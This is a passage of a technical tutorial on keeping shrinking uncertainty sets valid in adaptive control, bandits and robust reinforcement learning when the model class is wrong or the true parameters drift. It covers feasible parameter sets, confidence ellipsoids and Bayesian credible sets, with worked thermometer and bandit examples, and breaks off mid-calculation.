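# Keeping a shrinking uncertainty set valid when the model is wrong or the world changes

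## What a shrinking uncertainty set assumes

An agent that acts in a system it does not fully know has to decide how far to trust its model of that system. For example, a controller that heats a building does not know exactly how fast the walls lose heat, and a program that picks advertisements does not know how often people will click on each one. Instead of relying on a single model, the agent can keep an uncertainty set, which contains all the models, or all the values of a model's parameters, that it still considers possible. It starts with a broad set, acts, and removes whatever the observed results contradict. Control engineers have used such sets since at least the early 1970s. Researchers also use them in reinforcement learning and in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly picks an action and sees only the reward of that action.

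Shrinking the set lets a controller be less cautious. Parsi, Iannelli and Smith (2020), in *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control*, describe a controller that plans with a "tube", a sequence of regions containing every future state that any model in the set and any allowed disturbance could produce. The whole tube must stay within the safety limits. Shrinking the set gives a tube that lies inside the old one, so the controller may take actions it previously had to rule out. However, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership*, point out that while an oversized set leads to over-conservative control, a set that misses the true system may lead to unsafe behaviour. Shrinking must therefore preserve coverage, meaning that the set contains the true parameter, either for certain or with a stated probability.

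### Three constructions

The feasible parameter set starts from a hard bound on the noise. Take a linear system $x_{t+1}=A^*x_t+B^*u_t+w_t$, where $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ the control input and $w_t$ a disturbance that never leaves a known bounded set $W$. Write $\theta^*=(A^*,B^*)$ for the unknown parameters and $z_t$ for the state and input stacked together. After $T$ steps the set is

$$\Theta_T=\bigcap_{t=0}^{T-1}\{\theta : x_{t+1}-\theta z_t\in W\}.$$

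A parameter stays in the set if, at every step, $W$ contains the disturbance that would make the parameter consistent with the observation. The true parameter always stays, because the disturbance it needs is the one that actually occurred. This argument uses no statistics. Xu and Li (2024), in *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems*, note that the set stays valid for non-random noise as long as the bound holds.

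As a one-dimensional example, let $y=\theta x+w$ with $|w|\le 1$ and a true $\theta$ of 2.3. Observing $y=5$ at $x=2$ limits $\theta$ to the interval from 2 to 3. Observing $y=9.2$ at $x=4$ narrows the interval to between 2.05 and 2.55. A third observation, $y=-12.3$ at $x=-5$, raises the lower end to 2.26, very close to the true value, because the noise in that observation was −0.8, near the edge of its range. An observation at $x=0$ would not have excluded any values of $\theta$.

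The exact intersection gains constraints at every step. Lu, Cannon and Koksal-Rivet (2020), in *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control*, avoid this by fixing the directions of the set's faces in advance and only moving the faces inward, which requires solving a few linear programs per step. The resulting set is somewhat larger than the exact one, but it still contains the true parameter and lies within the previous set. With either method, the agent never readmits a parameter it has excluded. *Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Non-asymptotic Guarantees* (2024) extends the analysis to nonlinear systems whose unknown parameters enter linearly.

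Where no hard noise bound is available, the usual choice is a confidence ellipsoid. The standard version comes from Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*. In round $t$ the agent picks an action, a vector $X_t$ in $d$ dimensions, and receives $Y_t=\langle X_t,\theta^*\rangle+\eta_t$, where $\eta_t$ is noise. Let $\hat\theta_t$ be the regularised least-squares estimate and let $V_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s\le t}X_sX_s^\top$ be the data matrix, which records how much the agent has explored in each direction ($\lambda>0$ is the regularisation weight). The set is

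$$C_t=\{\theta : \|\hat\theta_t-\theta\|_{V_t}\le\beta_t\},\qquad \beta_t=R\sqrt{2\log\frac{\det(V_t)^{1/2}}{\delta\,\det(\lambda I)^{1/2}}}+\sqrt{\lambda}\,S,$$

with $\|v\|_{V}=\sqrt{v^\top Vv}$. Here $S$ is an assumed limit on the length of $\theta^*$, $R$ is an assumed scale for the noise, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. The radius $\beta_t$ grows slowly, roughly with the square root of $\log t$. The matrix $V_t$ grows faster along any direction that the agent keeps exploring, so the ellipsoid narrows there and stays wide elsewhere.

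With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true parameter lies in $C_t$ in all rounds at once. Textbook regression intervals do not apply because the agent chooses its actions based on earlier noise, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues list several earlier papers that got this wrong. The successive ellipsoids need not be nested, but since the guarantee holds for all of them together, an agent may intersect them and keep the same probability of coverage.

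A Bayesian agent starts from a prior distribution over models, updates it to a posterior, and keeps a region that holds most of the posterior probability, known as a credible set. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, build one for a Markov decision process, a model in which each action in each state leads to a next state with some fixed probability. For state $s$ and action $a$, let $\bar p_{s,a}$ be the posterior mean of the vector of transition probabilities. The set is

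$$\mathcal P_{s,a}=\{p : \|p-\bar p_{s,a}\|_1\le\psi_{s,a}\},$$

where $\psi_{s,a}$ is the smallest radius for which the posterior probability that the true vector lies further away is below $\delta$ divided by the number of state–action pairs. There is no closed formula for it. The agent draws samples from the posterior, sorts their distances from the mean and reads off the quantile.

In Petrik and Russell's small example there are three possible next states, seen 3, 2 and 5 times, and a uniform prior. At $\delta=0.1$ the credible set has a radius of about 0.6, on a scale where two distributions can be at most 2 apart. The standard distribution-free interval for the same data has a radius of about 1.05. The credible set is smaller, but its guarantee depends on more assumptions. It treats the truth as random, drawn from the prior, and the data as fixed, whereas a confidence region does the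 reverse, so its stated 90% is only as good as the prior and the likelihood.

### What the agent does with the set

An optimistic agent acts on the most favourable model in its set. In the linear bandit it picks the pair

$$(X_t,\tilde\theta_t)=\arg\max_{x\in D_t,\ \theta\in C_{t-1}}\langle x,\theta\rangle,$$

where $D_t$ is the set of available actions, and then plays $X_t$. The usual yardstick for such an agent is regret, the expected reward it loses against always taking the best action:

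$$R_n=\sum_{t=1}^n\langle x_t^*-X_t,\ \theta^*\rangle,\qquad x_t^*=\arg\max_{x\in D_t}\langle x,\theta^*\rangle.$$

The argument for optimism depends entirely on coverage, the condition that $\theta^*$ is in the set. When it holds, the reward that the agent predicts for $X_t$ is at least as high as the best true reward, so the loss in that round is at most the gap between predicted and true reward for $X_t$. That gap is at most the width of the set in the direction $X_t$. The agent can therefore keep making a bad choice only while the set is wide in that direction, and each play makes the set narrower there. By summing the losses over $n$ rounds, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues bound the regret at order $d\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, so the average loss per round tends to zero. In their simulation of a two-dimensional bandit over 10,000 rounds, their smaller ellipsoid also gave far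 lower regret than the one from earlier work.

A robust agent chooses the policy with the best worst case:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\rho(\pi,P),$$

where $\rho(\pi,P)$ is the total reward of policy $\pi$ if $P$ is the true model. As long as the truth is in $\mathcal P$, the worst-case value is a floor under what the policy will really earn, and an operator can look at that floor before deciding whether to deploy the policy at all. Here the cost of a large set is timidity; *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that larger sets give more conservative policies. If the set no longer contains the truth, the optimist's upper bound and the robust agent's floor both lose their justification, although neither agent's calculation looks any different.

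### The assumptions

| Assumption | Feasible parameter set | Confidence ellipsoid | Bayesian credible set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth is in the class | Some parameter in the initial set reproduces the system, up to noise in $W$ | Expected reward is exactly linear in the action, and $\theta^*$ is no longer than $S$ | The likelihood has the right form and the prior gives weight to the truth |
| The truth is constant | One $\theta^*$ for the whole run | One $\theta^*$ for the whole run | All transitions come from one set of probabilities |
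| The noise behaves as stated | It never leaves $W$ | Its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $R$ | It follows the likelihood |
| The data are informative | Inputs excite every parameter; noise comes close to every part of the boundary of $W$ | Actions cover every direction that matters | Enough visits to each state and action |

The assumption that $\theta^*$ is constant is the easiest of these to overlook, because the notation only implies it by giving $\theta^*$ no time index. But Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues explicitly describe the weights as "unknown but fixed" in their talk slides.

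Uninformative data leave the set wide but valid, whereas a failure of the assumptions about model class, constancy or noise can make it invalid. Such a failure may be detectable with a feasible parameter set, because the constraints can become impossible to satisfy together and leave the set empty. An ellipsoid always contains its centre, so a failure can't be detected this way.

Setting the noise bound too high leaves some uncertainty that no amount of data removes, but setting it too low is worse, because the uncertainty set can then exclude the true parameter. Li and colleagues examine estimating the bound from the data, as the smallest value for which some parameter still fits every observation. This estimate never exceeds the true bound, so using it unadjusted to construct the set can exclude the true parameter. They therefore add a margin that shrinks as data accumulate.

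### What success looks like

Lu and colleagues prove that, under the right conditions, a feasible parameter set closes on the truth and on nothing else. They write the system as $x_{t+1}=D_t\theta^*+d_t+w_t$, where the agent knows $D_t$ and $d_t$ from the state and the input. The parameter $\theta^*$ is constant and lies in the initial set. The disturbances are independent over time and stay in $W$, a convex and bounded set. The bound is also tight: for every point on the boundary of $W$ and every distance $r>0$, the disturbance falls within $r$ of that point with probability at least $p_w(r)>0$. Finally, the inputs are persistently exciting, which means that $D_t$ stays bounded and that over any window of $N$ steps

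$$\sum_{j=t}^{t+N-1}D_j^\top D_j\succeq c\,I$$

for some $c>0$, so that no combination of parameters goes untested for long. Then any wrong parameter $\theta$ at distance $r$ or more from $\theta^*$ satisfies

$$\Pr\{\theta\in\Theta_t\}\le\left[1-p_w\!\left(r\sqrt{c/N}\right)\right]^{\lfloor t/N\rfloor},$$

and the set converges to the single point $\theta^*$ with probability 1.

The proof follows the one-dimensional example above. Excitation ensures that the wrong parameter's prediction is off by $r\sqrt{c/N}$ or more at least once in each window. If the disturbance then falls close enough to the right part of the boundary of $W$, the observation is consistent with the wrong parameter only if the disturbance was outside $W$, so the agent removes that parameter from the set. If the chance of this is 5% per window, the wrong parameter has about a 0.6% chance of still being in the set after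 100 windows.

The more often the noise comes near the edge of its range, the faster the whole set shrinks. For disturbances such as uniform or truncated Gaussian noise in a box, Li and colleagues show that the diameter falls roughly as $1/T$, against $1/\sqrt T$ for least-squares estimates. In their simulation of the flight dynamics of a Boeing 747, the feasible set was smaller than the 90% least-squares region and shrank faster. Under a more general boundary condition, Xu and Li obtain a bound of only $T^{-1/n}$ for noise spread uniformly over a ball in $n$ dimensions, because such noise rarely lands near any particular boundary point. They consider this bound too pessimistic to explain how well the method does in simulation. With unbounded Gaussian noise, the feasible set does not converge.

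Two of the conditions, the tight noise bound and persistent excitation, can be relaxed. If $W$ overstates the true range of the noise by up to $\rho$, the theorem of Lu and colleagues still guarantees that the set lies, in the limit, within a ball of radius $\rho\sqrt{N/c}$ around the truth. *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control with Persistent Excitation Conditions* (Lu and Cannon, 2022) requires excitation only on average, and shows that adding a small random signal to the control input can supply it. Lu and Cannon also concede that the tightness of the noise bound may be hard to verify. Even with these relaxations, the truth must still lie in the class and stay constant.

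### When the class is wrong or the truth moves

Misspecification means that no parameter in the class reproduces the true system. Its level $\varepsilon$ is the largest error of the best-fitting parameter. For a linear bandit whose true expected reward is some function $f$, that is

$$\varepsilon=\min_\theta\max_x|f(x)-\langle x,\theta\rangle|.$$

No linear model exactly fits a heater whose output levels off at high power, however much data the agent collects. The estimate converges to a best-fit parameter, which can depend on the power settings the agent sampled. Sampling low settings gives a steeper line than sampling high ones.

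Nonstationarity means that the true parameter changes over time, so that $\theta^*$ becomes a sequence $\theta_1,\theta_2,\dots$. Gradual change is drift, as when insulation ages; a sudden jump, as when someone leaves a window open, is a change point. A common way to limit both at once is a variation budget, an upper limit on the total change over the run. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2018), in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, write it as

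$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\|\le B_T.$$

The budget $B_T$ limits how much change occurs, but not when. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) illustrates this with two reward histories that each use up a budget of 3, one over the whole run and the other within the first third. A designer who knows only $B_T$ does not know which to expect.

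Once the truth moves, regret needs a moving benchmark as well. Dynamic regret compares the agent with the best action at each moment, and Cheung and colleagues take the worst case over all parameter sequences within the budget:

$$\sup_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T}\ \mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=1}^T\langle x_t^*-X_t,\ \theta_t\rangle\right],\qquad x_t^*=\arg\max_{x\in D_t}\langle x,\theta_t\rangle.$$

An agent can do well against one benchmark and badly against another. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 per round in the first half of a run of $T$ rounds and 0 in the second half, while another gives 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. An agent that always takes the first action has no regret against the best single action, but a regret of $T/2$ against the best action in each round.

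## Estimating when the set will lose the truth

A designer can often estimate in advance when an uncertainty set will exclude the true parameter. As data accumulate, sampling error shrinks, but the error from a wrong model stays constant and the error from a changing parameter grows. A set that accounts only for sampling error will therefore eventually become narrower than the error from either of these other sources.

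Suppose an agent estimates the temperature $\theta$ of a room with a thermometer whose readings have a standard deviation of 1 degree. It averages its first $n$ readings and keeps the interval that extends $1.96/\sqrt n$ degrees to either side of the average. If the readings are independent, Gaussian and centred on $\theta$, this interval contains $\theta$ with probability 95%. Halving its width takes four times as many readings.

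### The arithmetic of bias and drift

Now suppose the thermometer reads 0.1 degrees too high. The agent's model has no term for such an offset, so the average converges to the best-fit parameter $\theta+0.1$. The half-width of the interval falls to the size of the bias when

$$\frac{1.96}{\sqrt n}=0.1,\qquad n=\left(\frac{1.96}{0.1}\right)^2\approx 384.$$

At that point coverage is down to 50%, because the interval contains $\theta$ only if the average falls below $\theta+0.1$. Coverage drops below 90% much earlier, after about 43 readings. In general, for noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a bias $b$, coverage falls to 50% at $(1.96\,\sigma/b)^2$ readings, so halving the bias quadruples that number.

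For drift, suppose the thermometer is accurate but the room warms by 0.001 degrees per reading. The average of all readings describes the temperature halfway through the run, so it lags behind the current temperature by about $0.001\,n/2$. The lag overtakes the half-width when

$$\frac{0.001\,n}{2}=\frac{1.96}{\sqrt n},\qquad n=\left(\frac{3.92}{0.001}\right)^{2/3}\approx 249.$$

By then the room has warmed by only a quarter of a degree, much less than the noise in a single reading. For a drift of $v$ per step, the threshold is $(3.92\,\sigma/v)^{2/3}$.

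| Readings | Half-width | Coverage with a bias of 0.1 | Lag with a drift of 0.001 | Coverage with that drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.39 | 92% | 0.01 | 95% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 83% | 0.05 | 92% |
| 249 | 0.12 | 65% | 0.12 | 50% |
| 384 | 0.10 | 50% | 0.19 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 11% | 0.50 | below 0.1% |

With a constant bias, more data makes the agent more certain of a value that is 0.1 degrees off, much as a Bayesian posterior concentrates around the best-fit parameter, but it does not make the estimate itself worse. *Prediction of Rare Channel Conditions using Bayesian Statistics and Extreme Value Theory* (2024), a study of wireless links, shows that any non-zero bias drives the coverage of a two-sided interval to zero as the sample grows, but adds that the interval can still be accurate if the bias is small. An agent that only needs the temperature to within half a degree can tolerate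 a bias of 0.1. Drift eventually makes the estimate itself worse. In the example, the typical error of the average is smallest at about 126 readings and grows with each reading after that.

A sudden change is even worse for an agent with a long history. If the temperature jumps by 0.5 degrees after $m$ readings and the agent keeps averaging everything, the interval becomes wide enough to cover the remaining error only when the total number of readings reaches $(0.5\,m/1.96)^2$. That total is about 650 if the jump comes after 100 readings, and about 65,000 if it comes after 1,000. An agent that intersects its successive intervals can't recover.

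A more cautious radius only delays the point at which the set loses the truth. For noise with Gaussian-like tails, Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, quote a standard inequality that gives a half-width of $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)/n}$, where $\delta$ is the failure probability. With $\sigma=1$ and $\delta=0.05$ this is $2.72/\sqrt n$, which falls below a bias of 0.1 at about 738 readings instead of 384. The confidence ellipsoid of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, which must hold in all rounds at once, is wider still. In one dimension, with $R=\lambda=S=1$, its radius falls below 0.1 after about 2,200 readings.

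The feasible parameter set excludes the true value much sooner. Uniform noise with a standard deviation of 1 ranges over $\pm1.73$. If the thermometer reads 0.1 too high, the set excludes $\theta$ as soon as the noise lands within 0.1 of the top of its range, which happens in 2.9% of readings. Coverage is below one half after 24 readings, when the set is still almost 0.3 degrees wide on average. The set fails this early because it shrinks as $1/T$, the same property that makes it attractive when its assumptions hold.

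Calculating either threshold requires an estimate of $b$ or $v$. A variation budget gives a rough estimate of $v$. A budget of 3 spread evenly over 10,000 steps means a drift of 0.0003 per step, and an agent that averages all its readings reaches the threshold at about 555 readings. But if all the variation occurs in a single jump, the set can lose the truth at the next step. With several parameters, the designer has to compare the error with the set's width in each direction. An ellipsoid is narrowest along the directions the agent has explored most, so an error of equal size in every direction puts the truth outside the set along those directions first.

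### Silent exclusion

Silent exclusion occurs when the set no longer contains the truth but is not empty and triggers no alarm. The miscalibrated thermometer is an example. Its readings fit $\theta+0.1$ exactly as well as an accurate thermometer's readings would fit the true temperature $\theta$. The residuals, the differences between readings and predictions, therefore look normal, and even a feasible parameter set never becomes empty, because it always contains $\theta+0.1$. No test on these readings alone can reveal the offset, so the agent needs a second thermometer or some other outside reference.

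The agent can detect drift from its readings, but often only after the set has lost the truth. It could compare the averages of the first and second halves of its readings. At 249 readings, when coverage has already fallen to 50%, the expected difference is 0.12 degrees with a standard error of 0.13, so the comparison will usually show nothing unusual. A test at the 5% significance level has an even chance of detecting the drift only at about 395 readings, when coverage is below 3%.

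*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with the official count of US adults who had received a first COVID-19 dose. By May 2021 a survey of Facebook users, with about 250,000 responses a week, overestimated the share by 17 percentage points. A 95% interval from a sample of that size extends only about a quarter of a point to either side, even after allowing for the survey's weighting. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per wave was 14 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a list of addresses, produced intervals that contained the official figure in 10 out of 11 waves.

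The Facebook survey under-represented people without a college degree by nearly 20 points and did not correct for education, which explains part of its error. Bradley and colleagues express the error as an effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample with the same mean squared error. For the Facebook survey in April 2021, it was below 10. The same calculation for the miscalibrated thermometer caps the effective sample size at $1/b^2=100$, so a million readings estimate the temperature no better than 100 readings from an accurate instrument.

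*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) derives a general form of the table's falling coverage for polls of close elections. If pollsters reach a constant fraction of the population, and willingness to respond has a constant correlation with voting intention, the error measured in standard errors grows with $\sqrt n$. Intervals from large samples should therefore miss the true value. The error in the vaccination surveys was discovered only because an official count existed, and an agent that learns from a single stream of data usually has no such count.

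### The robust agent's false guarantee

Kurtz and van Parys write the robust agent's floor as an implication. They state it for costs; for rewards it reads

$$P^*\in\mathcal P\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \rho(\pi,P^*)\ \ge\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\rho(\pi,P),$$

where $P^*$ is the true model and the other symbols are as before. If $P^*$ lies outside $\mathcal P$, the implication still holds but places no limit on the reward.

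Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a risky action gives 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing. After roughly ten trials, the agent's set for $p$ is $[0.3,0.9]$. The risky action's worst-case average reward is 0.3, so the agent takes the safe one. After roughly 970 trials, gathered during an exploration phase, the set has shrunk to $[0.62,0.68]$. The worst case is now 0.62, so the agent switches to the risky action. But $p$ has meanwhile fallen to 0.4, so the agent averages 0.4 per round when it expects at least 0.62. With the older, wider set, it would have kept taking the safe action and received 0.5.

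If the agent now averages its new results with the old ones, it must play the risky action about 1,000 more times before the lower end of its interval falls below 0.5, and it loses about 100 units of reward in the process. With only ten earlier trials, a few failures would have lowered that end below 0.5.

The direction of the error matters. If $p$ had risen to 0.8, the set would also have excluded the truth, but the floor of 0.62 would still have been valid. *Prediction of Rare Channel Conditions* makes a similar point about one-sided bounds, whose coverage tends to 0 or 1 depending on the sign of the bias. A designer who knows which way the world is likely to change can therefore sometimes tell whether a robust agent is at risk.

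In the example above, the reward falls short of the floor by exactly the distance between $p$ and the set. In problems with many steps, the shortfall can be much larger. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) includes a test problem with a chain of 30 states, in which the best action moves the agent forward with probability 0.95 and otherwise sends it back to the start. Reaching the end takes about 69 steps on average. If the agent's set for that probability is $[0.94,0.96]$, the worst-case average is about 84 steps. If the true probability is 0.90, which is 0.04 below the set, the average is about 202 steps.

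Published guarantees for robust planning assume that the set contains the truth. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) obtains a lower bound on the true value by assuming a known limit on the distance between the estimated and the true transition probabilities. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) assumes that the radius of the set can be chosen to contain the true distribution with any desired confidence. These assumptions can be reasonable for a fixed system and well-understood data, but both fail in the situations described above, and the failure cannot be detected from the shrinking set itself.

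One method used by Suilen and colleagues builds intervals for the transition probabilities that contain the truth with a stated probability, but its formula assumes samples from a fixed distribution. They left this method out of their experiments with a changing environment because its guarantees "lose all meaning" when the distribution changes. They also measure how far a guarantee is wrong by subtracting the performance on the true system from the performance predicted with the learned model, so a positive difference means that the prediction was too high. This measure is useful in simulation, where the true system is available, but a deployed agent can only estimate it from the rewards it receives.

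One response is to ask for a guarantee that weakens gradually outside the set. Kurtz and van Parys discuss an existing approach, called satisficing, that bounds the cost by a target plus a constant times the distance between the predicted parameter and the true one:

$$f(x,p^*)\le f_0+\alpha\,d(p_0,p^*).$$

Here $x$ is the decision, $p_0$ the prediction, $p^*$ the truth, $f_0$ the target cost and $\alpha$ the rate at which the guarantee weakens. They prove that, under fairly mild convexity conditions, some solution to this problem is also an ordinary robust decision for some radius. So a robust decision can have a useful guarantee beyond its nominal set if the designer chooses the radius for that purpose. Their own method compares a decision with the best robust decision at every radius and limits the largest excess. It can be used without knowing how wrong the prediction is, but the limit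 isn't guaranteed to be small, and for some problems no decision does well at every radius.

Experiments suggest that continued learning helps too. *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) trains agents on simulated control tasks with unknown physical parameters, such as mass and friction. The method re-estimates the uncertainty set from recent experience and chooses actions that do well in the set's less favourable part. In one test, the researchers gave the agents initial sets that did not contain the true parameters, and moved those parameters from 1.25 to 2 widths from the centre. Robust policies that kept to the given set lost performance faster than the methods that re-estimated the parameters. The re-estimated sets could move outside the initial one, which a set built by intersection cannot do.

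In a second test, on a simulated running robot, they changed the parameters every 50 steps, and their method again obtained the highest reward. But they drew all the new values from the initial set, so an agent that kept that set unchanged would always have covered the true values. Neither test comes with a guarantee for parameters outside the set.

### How an agent's own choices hide the error

The robust agent in the example keeps playing the action it is wrong about, so evidence against its set accumulates. An agent that avoids such an action gets no such evidence. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and an optimistic agent's set for the success probability of another has shrunk to $[0.2,0.45]$. The agent takes the first action because 0.5 is greater than 0.45. If the second action's probability now rises to 0.8, the agent can go on losing 0.3 per round indefinitely, because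 the first action still gives 0.5 and nothing the agent observes contradicts its set.

A robust agent is even more likely to neglect the uncertain action in this way, because it judges that action by the lower end of the set. With the wide set $[0.3,0.9]$, it takes the safe action and learns nothing more about $p$ unless someone makes it explore. The wide set protected the agent when $p$ fell to 0.4, but it would also keep the agent on the safe action if $p$ rose to 0.9.

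Standard optimistic algorithms reduce the problem by letting the interval of a neglected action widen slowly. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, examine a common one, UCB-1, which plays the action with the highest value of

$$\bar X_t(i)+B\sqrt{\frac{\xi\log t}{N_t(i)}},$$

where $\bar X_t(i)$ is the average reward of action $i$ so far, $N_t(i)$ the number of times the agent has played it, $B$ an upper limit on the rewards and $\xi$ a constant. Since $\log t$ keeps growing, the agent eventually tries every action again. However, the waiting times become longer and longer. With $B=1$ and $\xi=1/2$, the agent plays an action that is worse than the best by 0.1 about $50\log t$ times in $t$ rounds. Around round 3,000 that means one trial every 60 rounds, and around round 100,000 one every 2,000. A change in that action can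 go unnoticed for at least as long.

Garivier and Moulines prove that for any algorithm that plays some action too rarely, there is a possible change that it would miss for a long time. For UCB-1, the resulting loss over $T$ rounds is of order $T/\log T$, which is almost proportional to $T$.

In their simulation, three actions succeed with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 over 10,000 rounds, except that the third's probability is 0.9 between rounds 3,000 and 5,000. UCB-1 responded quickly to the rise because it had rarely played the third action, so that action's interval was still wide. When the probability fell back to 0.4, the interval was narrow and the agent took a very long time to return to the first action. By then it had collected up to 2,000 results at the higher rate, and it would need about 8,000 at the lower rate to bring the average down to 0.5, the first action's rate. The optimism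 term reduces that number somewhat, but only 5,000 rounds remained. In a second simulation, where one action's success rate rose and fell smoothly, UCB-1 failed to keep track of which action was best.

An agent's choices can hide an error in its model even when the environment doesn't change. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyses an agent with a wrong model class in a stationary environment. The agent's policy determines what data it sees, those data determine which models in its class fit best, and the best-fitting models determine the policy. The agent can settle into behaviour that is rational given its beliefs and produces data that fit them, even though its model is wrong about actions it no longer takes. In the heater example, an agent that believes output rises in proportion to power, and therefore uses only low settings, will find its belief confirmed every day.

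Xie and colleagues define a related problem that arises even when the model class is right. Parameters are non-identifiable under a policy if other parameters would produce the same distribution of observations under that policy. In one of their tasks, a moving point has to get around an obstacle of unknown size. The agent can learn how fast the point moves from a single step, but it can learn the obstacle's size only by touching it, which is penalized. An agent that stays well clear of the obstacle will never discover an error in its size estimate. The error does little harm until the agent becomes confident enough to pass close by.

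The direct remedy is to try neglected actions deliberately. In their experiments with a changing environment, Suilen and colleagues made the agent follow its optimistic policy 80% of the time and spread the remaining 20% evenly over the other actions. In the two-action example above, the agent would try the second action once every five rounds on average. While that action's success probability is still 0.3, each trial lowers the expected reward by 0.2, an average loss of 0.04 per round, but provides data that would expose a change.

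## Checking a Bayesian posterior that may rest on a wrong model

A Bayesian agent rarely rules out a model completely, but its credible set can shrink around wrong models. Bayes' rule only moves probability between models that the prior allows. If none of them is true, the probabilities still add up to one and usually concentrate as data arrive.

### Where the posterior goes

With enough data, the posterior usually settles on the models closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $q$ is the true density of an observation and $p_\theta$ its density under parameter $\theta$, this divergence is

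$$D(q\,\|\,p_\theta)=\int q(y)\,\log\frac{q(y)}{p_\theta(y)}\,dy.$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much lower an observation's log-probability is under the model than under the truth, averaged over observations from the true system. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

Suppose the observations are independent. Each one changes the log posterior odds of $\theta$ against $\theta'$ by $\log[p_\theta(y)/p_{\theta'}(y)]$, and the average of this change is $D(q\,\|\,p_{\theta'})-D(q\,\|\,p_\theta)$. The odds therefore grow exponentially in favour of the closer parameter. Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, summarise the result as

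$$p(\theta\mid y_1,\dots,y_n)\approx p(\theta)\,e^{-n\,(d(\theta)-d^*)},$$

where $d(\theta)$ is the divergence and $d^*$ its smallest value. If a parameter's divergence is only 0.01 above the smallest, 1,000 observations reduce its odds against the best-fit parameter by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove such a result for classes that may have infinitely many parameters. If the prior puts enough probability near the closest model and the class is not too complex, the posterior probability outside a shrinking neighbourhood of that model tends to zero.

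The closest model may or may not give the right answer to the agent's question. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a regression that assumes Gaussian noise can still find the right curve when the real noise isn't Gaussian. But if a thermometer in a room at 20 degrees gets stuck at 100 for 1% of its readings, the closest Gaussian model has a mean of 20.8, and the posterior concentrates there instead of at 20. In regression and bandit problems, the divergence is also averaged over the inputs, which is why the heater's best-fit parameter depends on the power settings the agent sampled.

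If several models are equally close to the truth, the posterior can alternate between them forever. Gelman and Shalizi credit this result to a 1966 paper by Berk. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, illustrate the problem with a coin and two models, which put the probability of heads at 0.2 and 0.8. If the coin is fair, both models are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 100 tosses, 55 heads and 45 tails give odds of about a million to one in favour of 0.8. In more than a third of such runs, one side of the coin leads by at least ten.

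If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the posterior settles on 0.8, the closer of the two rates, but it takes longer than it would if 0.8 were the true rate. After 50 tosses, the posterior still favours 0.2 in about 6% of runs, compared with less than one run in a million when the true rate is 0.8.

### Why the width is wrong as well

Even if the best-fit parameter is what the agent wants to know, the credible set around it can be too narrow or too wide, because the posterior's width comes from the model, while the estimate's error depends on how the data actually vary.

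Write $\theta^\dagger$ for the best-fit parameter and $s_i(\theta)$ for the score, the derivative of $\log p_\theta(y_i)$ with respect to $\theta$. Two matrices matter:

$$H=-\mathbb E\left[\nabla^2\log p_\theta(y)\right]_{\theta=\theta^\dagger},\qquad J=\operatorname{Cov}\left[s_i(\theta^\dagger)\right].$$

$H$ is the average curvature of the log-likelihood per observation, and $J$ describes how much the log-likelihood's slope varies between observations. Near its peak $\hat\theta$, the log-likelihood of $n$ observations falls off as $-\tfrac n2(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top H(\theta-\hat\theta)$, so in large samples the posterior is close to a Gaussian with covariance $H^{-1}/n$.

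To find the actual error of $\hat\theta$, note that the scores sum to zero there. Expanding that sum around $\theta^\dagger$ gives

$$0\approx\sum_{i=1}^n s_i(\theta^\dagger)-nH(\hat\theta-\theta^\dagger),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat\theta-\theta^\dagger\approx H^{-1}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i(\theta^\dagger).$$

For independent observations, the covariance of the right-hand side is $H^{-1}JH^{-1}/n$. Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance, because $J$ sits between two copies of $H^{-1}$. In a correct model $H=J$, and the two covariances agree. Otherwise, credible sets do not in general have their stated coverage, as *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (Frazier, Kohn and colleagues, 2023) explains.

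For example, suppose a thermometer has no offset and its readings have a variance of 4, but the agent's model assumes a variance of 1. The score is $y_i-\theta$, so $H=1$ and $J=4$. With a flat prior, the posterior has variance $1/n$, while the average of the readings has variance $4/n$. The nominal 95% interval extends $1.96/\sqrt n$ to either side, which is only 0.98 of the true standard error $2/\sqrt n$. Its coverage is

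$$\Pr(|Z|<0.98)\approx 67\%,$$

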